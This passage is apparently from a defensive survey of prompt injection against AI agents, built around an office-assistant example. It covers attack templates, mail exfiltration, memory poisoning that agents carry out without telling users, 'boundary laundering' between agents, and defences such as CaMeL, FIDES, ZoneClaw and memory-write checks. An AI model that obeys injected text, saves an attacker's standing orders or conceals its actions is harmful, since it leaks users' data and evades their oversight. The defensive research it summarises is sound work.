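Changing goals may at least take little effort. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found an attack template built on the pretense that the agent is inside a simulation. With only small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 attacks that used it. Since each scenario has its own harmful action, that participant could pursue many goals by replacing a sentence or a few words. But the best wordings for coding agents mostly differed from those for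 other agents, so a template won't always work on both.

Participants in the Arena could also switch scenarios at any time, but the published analysis groups attempts by model, agent type and strategy, and doesn't follow participants from one goal to the next. The records of their attempts might show what people do after failing at a goal, though a new scenario also brought a new task and often a new kind of agent, so participants might have switched for reasons that had little to do with the goal.

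LivePI's design would suit a direct test better, because it already pairs the same wordings with five goals. But OpenClaw could reach the mail and wallet programs through its command tool, so blocking commands on that server might have stopped mail and payments as well. A fair test would need an agent like the office assistant, whose mail tool works without a shell.

Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that filters incoming text and checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack and interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. However, the researchers had added seven rules for the resources at stake in the test, including crypto wallets, firewall settings and email. They then repeated attacks with the same five goals and tested no others. They do not claim that the defence would protect against other attacks.

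### Six thousand emails and no leak

A public contest gives the best evidence on the other side. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 an email address and a file of secrets, and invited strangers to make it reveal the secrets. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that all of the roughly 6,000 emails failed.

If those emails were independent samples of what such attackers send, the true success rate per email would be below

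$$1 - 0.05^{1/6000} \approx 0.05\%$$

with 95% confidence. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' efforts to train models against injection are working, and it does suggest that a casual attacker with one email has little chance against a capable model.

The emails were not independent, though, and the agent's instructions forbade all three kinds of goal in advance. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), an earlier account written after 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders, printed the fifteen lines of security instructions. They named the secret file and told the agent never to reveal it. They also told the agent not to modify its own files, run commands or send data outside because of an email.

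After about 500 emails, the agent wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also started skipping messages as probable injections after a few hundred attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Many of the later emails therefore reached an agent that already expected attacks. The office assistant would receive the stranger's email among ordinary messages, with no such warning.

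Most participants made one-shot attempts, and the agent didn't reply to every message, which limited what they could learn from a failure. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. Some attempts, particularly fake support tickets and messages that impersonated someone in authority, came closer to succeeding than others.

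The contest also gave attackers only one goal. A request for a named secret file is easy to recognise as suspicious, because an assistant almost never has a good reason to email its credentials to a stranger. But forwarding ordinary mail or saving a note about the user's preferences is part of an assistant's normal work. The instructions banned other harmful actions too, but the contest gave people no reason to attempt them, so its result doesn't show how well those bans would hold.

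Opus 4.6 did far worse in other tests. It followed the injected instructions in every group-chat attack in LivePI. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, attacks on the model in a web browser succeeded in 80% of cases without additional safeguards and 7% with them. The contest shows that one model, when forewarned, can protect one secret from thousands of mostly simple emails, not that the model resists injections in general. Willison still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

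### Newer models

Developers have since reported much lower attack success rates, mostly in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. In the browser tests where attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded 80% of the time, attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.68% of the time without safeguards and 0% with them. In tests where the agent operated a whole computer, single attempts succeeded about 18% to 20% of the time against Opus 4.6 and about 0.4% of the time against Mythos Preview.

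Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% for coding agents, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker could adapt and had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the Arena.

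Later models appear to have continued the trend. In its agent safety tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection, whether the agent was writing code, operating a computer or browsing. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the two models' system card, concludes that their resistance to indirect injection improved again.

These results all concern Anthropic's models, and most come from Anthropic's own tests. Outside researchers who let the attacker revise its attacks more have found much higher success rates on some recent models, as in the *BrowseSafe++* tests of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The figures don't contradict each other, because the tasks and attacks differ. A rate below 1% in a system card covers only the attacks tested, and other attackers may succeed more often.

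The headline figures also don't show which goals still work. Anthropic groups its injection results by where the agent is working, in separate sections for coding, computer use and browser use, and Zhao and colleagues group theirs by channel. An average success rate can fall a long way while one goal remains easy to achieve. If a test gave equal weight to 100 goals and an attacker always achieved one of them and never the others, the overall success rate would be 1%, but an attacker who could choose that goal would succeed every time.

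## Which of these goals do detectors and limits on data flow stop?

Blocking the shell protected the office only against attacks that need a shell command. The administrator could add defences that aren't tied to one tool. Detectors and trained resistance deal with the text the assistant reads, and tool-call checks examine the actions it attempts. With a fixed plan, the assistant chooses its actions before it opens any mail. Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, then restricts what the data may influence or where it may go.

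| Defence | What it observes | Where it acts | Run a command | Leak mail | Change the agent's own state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector or trained resistance | Wording of incoming text | Before or inside the model | Stops it if it recognises the text | Stops it if it recognises the text | Stops it if it recognises the text |
| Tool-call check | The call, and sometimes the user's request | Before the call runs | Stops it if a rule covers commands | Stops it if a rule covers recipients | Stops it if a rule covers memory and settings |
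| Fixed plan | The user's request | Before the agent reads outside text | Stops unplanned commands | Stops unplanned messages, but not a changed recipient | Stops unplanned writes, but not a planned note with bad content |
| Information-flow control | Source and permitted readers of data | Before the call runs | Stops it if commands need a trusted source | Stops data going to unauthorised readers | Stops it if writes need a trusted source, or if labels survive storage |

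### Detectors and trained resistance

A detector is usually a small language model that classifies incoming text as harmless or as an injection. Trained resistance means fine-tuning the agent's own model on examples of attacks so that it makes a similar judgement. If either works on the stranger's email, it stops every attacker goal, because the assistant never acts on the text. In principle, these defences have the broadest coverage of any, but to provide it they must recognise the injection.

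*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, tested 12 defences, two of which deal mainly with jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The table gives the results for some of the defences against injection.

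| Defence | How it works | Success rate of revised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark text by its source, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, then compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

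Meta SecAlign had let through only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The automated attackers could try many times and got feedback on their attempts, including the detectors' confidence scores. A stranger who sends one email has only one attempt and much less feedback, and the researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The researchers kept the goals of existing benchmarks and searched for new wording, so they did not test whether a detector that catches requests for passwords also catches a request to remember a preference. One of their successful texts does suggest that the goal matters, because it presented deleting a file as routine bookkeeping for a rescheduled meeting. Detectors could not flag such text without also flagging a lot of harmless mail. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models store preferences more readily than instructions to act, which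 also suggests that the goal matters.

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, GPT-5.6 Terra followed only one of 43 fixed injections, even with no defence. But Chang and colleagues got newly generated injections past all five defences they compared.

A detector also can't catch an attack in input it doesn't scan. Joos and Pradel tested coding agents with a classifier that scanned only the agent's opening prompt. It stopped about half of the attacks written into the task and none of those hidden in a malicious tool.

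### Checks on each tool call

A tool-call check runs after the model chooses an action and before the action takes effect. The call to forward mail looks much the same no matter how the attacker words the email. Rewording therefore helps the attacker less against this check than against a detector, but changing the goal may help more, because a rule limiting who can receive mail doesn't protect the model's memory.

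As Mellafe Zuvic's redirected payout showed, the check has to cover a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, use a second language model to ask three things about each call:

- Does the tool suit the assistant's role?
- Does the call serve something the user asked for?
- Do its arguments match the people and limits the user named?

If the user asks for a message to a colleague and an injection changes the recipient, the question about arguments should catch it. In the office example, the user asked only for a summary, so a forwarding rule and a new system prompt should both fail the question about purpose. The checking model works from the system prompt, the user's request and a short record of earlier calls, and does not receive the stranger's email.

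This design doesn't need a list of forbidden goals, so it could cover all three kinds. Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average utility loss of 1.45%, but they used hand-written attacks and did not revise them against the defence. In their AgentDojo tests, six of the seven ways of wording an indirect injection succeeded less than 4% of the time even with no defence, so most of the improvement there came from the seventh. After a refusal, the agent gets one chance to propose a better call without the outside text, and that call runs unchecked.

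*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* also tested a second model as a judge of each call. The judge added no security, but there was only one successful attack to prevent, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit. The judge also blocked legitimate calls, which left 11.5% of harmless tasks incomplete. The tests did not include attacks that pass through memory from one session to another.

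A further problem with coding agents is that a tool call may not show what a program will do. In one of Joos and Pradel's attacks, a tool described as a software patch validator validated the patch but also deleted a system file of password data. The agent's record showed only a successful validation. Joos and Pradel's defence, AgentBouncer, therefore checks system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

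The program waits while AgentBouncer's language model checks the request, so a refused deletion never happens. Another defence, AgentSentinel, monitors similar events but stops the program only after they happen. With AgentSentinel, 33.82% of attacks succeeded, about three times the rate with AgentBouncer, and in 24 cases the full harm had occurred before AgentSentinel acted. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds to each task.

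For these agents, AgentBouncer covers commands and most attempts to send data out. Network requests go through a separate program that shows the judge the full web address and, for ordinary web requests, the data being sent.

Lasting changes are harder to judge. Five of 20 attempts succeeded in writing malicious code into a file that runs whenever a terminal opens, because the judge received the file's name but not its new content. The judge could miss changes to an agent's instruction files for the same reason, since a useful note and an attacker's rule would produce the same write request. Joos and Pradel also warn that an action may not look unsafe at the time if it causes harm only after the run, such as adding code that a later automated build executes.

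### Plans fixed before the agent reads the mail

A system can also decide on its tool calls before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this in CaMeL (2025), building on a design that Willison had proposed in 2023. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
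2. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps the results in variables, whose contents the privileged model never reads.
3. If the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. Before each call, the software checks the data going into it against a security policy.

For the morning's mail, the program would fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the result. It has no step for running a command, creating a forwarding rule or editing the prompt file, and the stranger's text could not add one, so the fixed plan stops all three goals for this request. The text could still distort the summary, and in other programs it might affect which of the existing branches runs.

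It doesn't protect the data inside planned steps, though. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has changed that address. The program sends one message, as planned, but to the wrong person. CaMeL's policy is meant for such cases. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and the policy uses this record to allow or deny the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what this blocks.

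A planned memory write has a similar weakness. If the user asks the assistant to summarise the mail and save anything useful, the plan includes a call to the memory tool, and the assistant may save content from the stranger's text. Fixed plans also work poorly for some jobs. Joos and Pradel note that a coding agent has to change its plan when a test fails.

### One leak, step by step

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, which uses similar labels but lets the agent plan as it goes. Each label has two parts. Integrity $i$ is either trusted or untrusted, and $R$ is the set of people who may read the data. When the model combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

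$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\ R_1 \cap R_2).$$

The result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read it.

Say the stranger's email has the label (untrusted, {user, stranger}), and a colleague's message about salaries has the label (trusted, {user, colleague}). After reading both, the model is working in a context labelled (untrusted, {user}). The email persuades it to propose sending the salaries to the stranger. Before the mail tool runs, software outside the model can apply two rules:

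- **Trusted decision:** both the decision to send and the recipient must come from trusted data. The address comes from the stranger's email, so the software refuses.
- **Permitted readers:** every recipient must be allowed to read the data. The stranger may not read the salaries, so this rule refuses as well.

The wording of the email makes no difference, because the rules depend on where it came from.

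An assistant could do very little after opening its inbox if any untrusted email made its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, and the planning model works with the variables' names. A separate model without tools can summarise the contents. The planning model may open a variable if it has to, but its context then becomes untrusted and the software restricts later tool calls.

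On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. AgentDojo had counted three successes with the rules on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and excluded cases in which the software had blocked the call, the rules permitted the action or the attack changed only some text. The zero therefore means that no injection broke the rules, but an injection could still do harm that the rules allow.

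Costa and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the data in a call, so an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. ZombieAgent leaked data this way, through the order in which ChatGPT opened a set of prepared addresses. The trusted-decision rule would block addresses from an attacker's email, but a rule that checked only the contents of each address could allow them.

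The trusted-decision rule can cover commands, forwarding rules and edits to the prompt file, but only if the developers mark the tools involved as consequential. If they regard saving a note as harmless, the software will not check it.

### A permitted recipient and a false total

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow an outgoing message if it passes either of the two rules. An assistant that has read untrusted mail can therefore still write to people entitled to the information. But the stranger could also get the assistant to send the salaries to the colleague who wrote about them. No one else would learn the salaries, so the rule limits the harm, but the assistant would still have sent a message the user never wanted. If the attacker controlled the colleague's account, the same message would be a leak.

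Restricting what messages contain can help prevent data theft. Costa and colleagues' policies let an agent in an untrusted context post Slack messages if they contained no web addresses and went only to permitted readers. A similar ban on web addresses would have stopped the Copilot Cowork leak, in which data left through image addresses even though the user was the only recipient.

Information-flow control is much weaker against false statements. Chang and colleagues describe a $500 invoice with hidden instructions to report a total of $50. The agent calls no extra tool and sends nothing to an outsider. The quarantined model produces a summary for the user, as it should, but the total is wrong.

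The label records that the total came from an untrusted invoice, but a correct total would have the same label. Software could refuse to show the user anything untrusted, but then the assistant couldn't summarise mail from strangers. The label is more useful if the total later goes into a payment, because a rule can require either that the amount come from trusted data or that the user confirm it.

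### A rule that comes back without its label

When an agent retrieves a stored instruction to send every invoice to an outside address, it treats the instruction as the user's own guidance. If the memory keeps only the text, without recording where it came from, both the decision to send an invoice and the choice of recipient appear to come from a trusted source. The trusted-decision rule that stopped the salary leak would not stop this leak.

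Chang and colleagues argue that information-flow control needs separate controls on memory for this reason. But whether the label is lost depends partly on how developers build the memory. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, anything a tool writes to storage gets a label that reflects the call and the data behind it. If real memory kept that label and restored it on loading, the rule would still be labelled untrusted. Programs that summarise conversations into memory would also have to preserve labels, because they may save a rule without the agent calling a tool.

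Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same loss between agents. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on data, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database passed into the summary, which the coordinating agent then put into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

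Their remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 0.0% with this remedy, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 12.9% without CaMeL. The small difference between the two versions of CaMeL suggests that the benchmark contains few attacks of this kind.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, July 2026) also keeps labels attached as agents pass work to one another. The labels describe what a step does, such as reading credentials, sending data outside or running code. A language model helps assign them, and the system then uses fixed rules to check the whole chain of work for dangerous combinations. It holds back irreversible actions until this check is complete, so it can stop a theft in which one agent reads a secret, another rewrites it and a third sends it.

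SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate on four benchmarks from 69.3% to 12.7%. The benchmarks include harmful requests from users as well as injections, and the rate fell from 71.8% to 11.8% on the one that covers prompt injection. The fixed rules depend on accurate labels, and a model that misreads a step may leave out a label the rules need.

SafeFlow's seven default labels cover commands and exfiltration well, but none covers a lasting change to an agent's memory. SafeFlow blocks untrusted content that reaches a planner or a tool policy. This might catch an attempt to loosen permissions, but an ordinary-looking note written to memory might match none of its rules. Developers can add a label for memory writes before they deploy the system.

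### Does the Rule of Two cover self-modification?

Labelling every piece of data takes a good deal of engineering. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, is a simpler guide for developers. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
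- **C:** it can "change state or communicate externally".

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta suggests that an email assistant read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is wider than his condition about sending data out, because it would also cover an agent that deletes files without contacting anyone. It is less clear whether property C covers an agent's changes to itself. A commentary published the next day under the same title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises this question about the phrase "change state". It suggests that Meta probably meant any action that alters something, and adds that including the agent's internal state would be crucial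 for agents with a lasting scratch pad.

Meta's examples concern bookings, web forms and production systems. Its options for the email assistant restrict sending mail and don't mention memory. A developer who followed them literally could require approval for every outgoing message but let the assistant save the stranger's rule without approval. If "state" includes memory, instruction files and permissions, changes to them need the same restriction.

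Even on that wider reading, counting properties within a session leaves the same gap as it does with the trifecta, because memory carries text from one session to the next. Suppose an assistant reads public web pages and saves notes in one session, with no access to private data. It has properties A and C, which the rule allows. In a new session it reads private files and sends mail but takes in nothing from outside, so it has B and C, which the rule also allows. If a web page planted an instruction in the notes during the first session, the assistant could follow it in the second and leak the files. To close the gap, developers would have to count memory as an untrustworthy input whenever an earlier session could have written outside text into it.

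Meta says the rule supplements the practice of giving agents as few permissions as possible, and cautions that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

### What strict limits cost

A common objection is that limits this strict make agents useless, and the measured loss of usefulness is large in some settings. The table shows Costa and colleagues' figures for the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

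| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the loss in three of the four settings. In the travel setting, the rules themselves did little harm, but GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at greater length, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, so better models may reduce the loss further.

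They can't remove all of it, because some tasks conflict with the rules. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The user may well want this, but software that has only an untrusted file and a proposed payment to check can't determine that the file is harmless.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons leave out the user's time. Many real agents ask for permission before any consequential action, so an unprotected agent's high score depends on a person always being available to approve. With information-flow control, the software needs to ask only when a tool call breaks the rules. They tested agents running o3-mini on AgentDojo and counted the approvals needed for the tasks the agents completed.

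| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent that asks only when a call fails the rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the paper's own extension of FIDES, tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. On a second benchmark, where agents commented on posts or voted for them, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. It also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with all four models tested. The limits did not hinder the agent because it could do these tasks without reading the untrusted posts.

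Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an email as trustworthy. If the email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But that endorsement also covers any instruction injected into the email, even one the user can't see. Chang and colleagues note that such a review works only if the user can see everything the agent will read.

The tests assumed that a person would refuse any malicious call. In practice, people who face frequent prompts start approving them without much thought, which is a reason to ask rarely. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that each prompt show the labels and the origin of the data. In the office example, a user could much more easily refuse a request to send the salary message to an address found in a stranger's email than a request to just "send an email".

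## What would protect an agent's stored instructions and permissions?

Information-flow control limits what the stranger's email can make the office assistant do now, but it may not stop a saved rule that the assistant later treats as trusted guidance. Chang and colleagues call for separate controls on what an agent writes to its own state and on how later tasks use that state. They don't regard the gap as a weakness in information-flow control itself.

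### Files the assistant cannot write

The administrator's simplest control is to keep the system prompt, the settings and the list of permitted tools in files that the operating system lets the assistant read but not change, so an injected order to rewrite the prompt fails. Every other agent on the machine needs the same protection, because Rehberger showed that two coding agents could loosen each other's permissions. After reading about that attack, Willison decided to run such agents in a locked-down container. Separate containers would keep the agents away from each other's files.

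A written rule about what an agent may do is weaker protection than a file it can't change. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted a harmless convention in an OpenClaw agent's memory, telling it to add a short review of risks to its documents. The agent followed the convention in 14 of 30 office tasks. It still did so in four tasks when its memory also contained a policy against unrequested additions, but never when the user's request ruled the convention out. Both remedies require someone to foresee the unwanted behaviour, which a user who doesn't know about an attack can't do.

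The administrator can't make the memory read-only as well without stopping the assistant from learning anything. It needs a different kind of protection.

### How general defences fared against MemGhost

General defences against prompt injection do not protect memory well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, trained a language model called MemGhost to write emails that make an agent save a false memory without telling its user. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback, because MemGhost is trained entirely on an imitation of the victim's agent. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent stored the memory, revealed nothing to the user and acted on the memory in a later session.

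With OpenClaw and GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases when the agent checked the mail on a schedule, and in 75.0% when the user asked for a summary. With Sonnet 4.6, in an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. The tests used only false memories that had changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when planted directly, so an arbitrary false memory would probably succeed less often.

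| Defence | What it examines or changes | Result against MemGhost |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel, an input filter | Each incoming email | Missed 91.59% of attacks |
| Meta SecAlign, a trained model | The model's response to injections | Stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases |
| AgentDoG, a monitor of the whole run | The full record of the agent's actions | Missed 93.46% of attacks with OpenClaw and 40.38% with the Claude Code agent |
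| A request to report all actions | The agent's answer to the user | Full success in 1.8% to 23.2% of cases, depending on the agent and model |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The last one looks strongest mostly because it made the attack visible. With OpenClaw and GPT-5.4, asking for a report cut full success from 75.0% to 1.8%, but the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected its later behaviour in 48.2%. The report therefore helps only if the user reads it and removes the memory.

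Zhang and colleagues conclude that memory filters reduce these attacks without eliminating them, but report no rate for any defence aimed at the memory write itself.

### Checks on each memory write

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured such defences using 1,227 cases and ten models. In some cases, the attacker planted a single false record. In others, the attacker spread the falsehood over several records that each looked harmless alone, or planted a rule that took effect only when a condition was met. One such rule would send a blind copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. The table shows how often the agent then did what the attacker wanted.

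| Defence | Single false record | Split over several records | Rule that waits for a condition | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check on each write | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model judging each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped most of the single false records with little effect on ordinary answers. It was less effective against rules that take effect later, which most resemble the stranger's order to copy future mail. When the agent saves such a rule, nothing harmful has happened yet, and checking one note can't show what it will do in combination with others. The cases were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who revised them to get past a particular check might succeed more often.

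ZoneClaw, a system by Ma and colleagues, lets an agent save suspicious notes but not act on them. It divides the agent's stored state into a trusted memory, a file of untrusted notes, and a policy file that no part of the agent can edit. One process reads emails and web pages and can write only to the untrusted notes. Another carries out the user's tasks and can't read those notes. A third, the gatekeeper, moves a note into trusted memory only after checking it against the policy and the memory's existing contents.

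The researchers tested two standing orders that an agent might pick up from outside content. One told the agent to blind-copy an outsider on the user's outgoing mail, and the other told it to repeat the user's chat posts in a second channel. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 carried out these orders in the following numbers of trials.

| Defence | Copied mail to an outsider | Copied posts to a second channel |
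|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Monitor reviewing each memory write | 8 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Check on each tool call | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

An outside mail address looks odd by itself, so the write monitor and the tool-call check often caught it. The second chat channel looked like a normal internal destination, so a defence could recognise it as wrong only by comparing it with the channel the user had already approved. Without that comparison, the gatekeeper promoted the attacker's order in 21 of 30 trials, compared with none with it.

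Across four models and four kinds of attack, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480. It also stopped all 30 attacks written with knowledge of its design. These attacks either forged evidence of approval or split the malicious instruction between two emails, but the researchers did not keep revising them after they failed. The prototype separates its processes through the software around the agent, not through the operating system, so the results provide little evidence of how well the barriers would resist a direct attack.

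In another test, the gatekeeper promoted ordinary facts from emails, such as a travel code and a project name, in all 30 trials. A false fact that looked equally ordinary might also get through.

### Labels that survive a summary

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) imagines a web page that tells an agent to send out the customer list whenever somebody mentions backups. The agent summarises the page in its own words, so the resulting note looks like the agent's own work. Louck calls this laundering. An attacker can also launder text by getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or by planting several notes that appear to confirm one another.

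In Louck's system, TMA-NM, software outside the model labels each write according to the channel it came through, such as the user's chat or an incoming email. A summary inherits the least trusted label among its sources. Before a consequential action, the software looks at the value that matters most for security, such as the recipient's address. It allows the action if

$$U = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad |C| \geq 2 \quad \text{or} \quad \text{the user has just approved this action.}$$

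Here $U$ is the set of untrusted memories that favour that value, and $C$ is the set of independent trusted sources that confirm it. An internal registry and a bank count as two sources, but ten copies of the stranger's email add nothing to $C$.

In tests on eight models, laundering succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against TMA-NM. Louck also used a program to check every reachable state of a small mathematical model of the system, which had three memory slots and up to two sessions. An untrusted memory could not cause a consequential action without confirmation or approval in any of the 3,270 states.

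This guarantee depends on the software identifying each channel correctly. It also covers only consequential actions, so a stranger's note could still distort what the assistant tells its user.

### Permission for a standing order

In Louck's design, an approval works once, for one exact action, so it no longer applies if the recipient changes afterward. Approving a forwarding rule requires more detail than approving a single message because the rule keeps forwarding mail. The user should see which messages it covers, who will receive them, when it ends and where the address came from. Software has to take these details from the tool call, since a hijacked assistant could describe the change misleadingly. Copilot's small "Memory updated" line gave the user none of them.

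Permission to send a message also shouldn't include permission to create a forwarding rule, a schedule or another agent. If the office's mail service has separate permissions for sending mail and changing settings, the administrator can let the assistant send mail freely but require approval for every new rule. The assistant must not be able to change the approval requirement, or an injection could make it turn the requirement off.

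An expiry date limits the damage from a malicious rule that gets through. If the user receives 40 messages a day, a rule that expires after 14 days can leak at most 560 of them, while a permanent rule leaks mail until somebody notices. This works only if the assistant can't renew the rule by itself. Asking the user to approve each renewal also gives them another chance to spot a mistake.

Neither Louck nor Ma and colleagues tested expiry dates or rules stored on a mail server. The argument for these controls is based on how standing orders work.

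### Telling the user's request from the stranger's

A user going on holiday may well want the assistant to forward all new mail to a colleague. A stranger could make the same request in the same words, so a filter that looks only at the wording will either block the user's request or allow the stranger's. Louck's labels avoid this problem because they depend on the channel through which a request arrives. If the user types both the request and the colleague's address into the chat, the software can show the proposed forwarding rule and create it once the user confirms. If the request appears only in an email, the assistant can report it but has no authority to carry it out.

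The case is harder when the user says, "Do what Dana's email asks", and the email gives a forwarding address. The user has authorised the job but may never have looked at the address. Under Louck's rule, the address is still untrusted if the system labels Dana's email as untrusted, so the software needs either two trusted sources that confirm the address or the user's approval of that particular address. Asking for approval is a nuisance if Dana's email is genuine, but it protects the user if someone has taken over Dana's account.

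An email may also claim that the user or the IT department has already approved the change, but that claim is still only text from an email. ZoneClaw's gatekeeper rejected a forged approval of this kind in all 15 trials because it doesn't accept one untrusted note as approval for another.

The channel a message arrives through is not good evidence that the user sent it when an outsider can write into the user's own channel, as with the AgentForger link and OpenClaw's group chats. For something as serious as forwarding all mail, the user could confirm the rule on a separate page that the assistant can't operate, so that a forged chat message alone couldn't create it.

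### What these controls cost

People want to say "keep my summaries short from now on" without filling in a form. If every remembered preference needed approval, many users would turn memory off or approve everything. The administrator could let the assistant save style preferences freely and require approval for any note that names a recipient, a tool or a permission. This division isn't perfect, because two of Ma and colleagues' attacks changed only which website or seller the agent relied on, and the user then got a wrong answer without any suspicious action.

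Checks on memory may add little overhead in ordinary use. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on long conversations that contained no attacks. Running all four together used 4.5% more tokens, and none of them caused a detectable loss of accuracy. But the check on sources treated every message as coming from the user, so it never had to block anything, and its real effect on token use and accuracy remains unknown.

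Measuring accuracy can also miss a defence's mistakes. One defence used a language model to judge each memory as the agent retrieved it, and withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 of these decisions found only two justified. The answers were about as accurate as before, perhaps because the missing memories often didn't matter, but a user would still be annoyed if the assistant couldn't recall something it had recalled the day before.

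ZoneClaw's main drawback is that it slows the agent down. In one test, its processes took 177 seconds to do what an unprotected agent did in 78, mostly because they waited for each other. The estimated cost of running the models rose by 74%. On 30 ordinary office tasks, the average score was 47.0%, compared with 50.6% without protection, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Cleaning up after the stranger's email

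Suppose the assistant carried out both of the stranger's orders before these controls were in place, and the user has since deleted the email. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that filtering the current prompt can't undo an earlier write. Telling the assistant to stop may not be enough either. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) includes a test for relapse when the user corrects the agent in the chat but the harmful entry stays in its memory.

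The administrator could work through the recovery in this order:

1. Remove the forwarding rule from the mail server, then suspend the assistant, its schedules and any agent it created.
2. Save a copy of the assistant's files and logs as evidence before changing them.
3. Find out when the assistant first read the email, and list everything it has changed since. The list should cover its memory, instruction files, skills, settings and schedules, as well as the settings of other agents on the machine.
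4. Restore the system prompt, the settings and the list of permitted tools from a copy made before the email arrived. A more recent backup could contain the stranger's changes.
5. Clean the memory, including summaries and other copies of the harmful entry.
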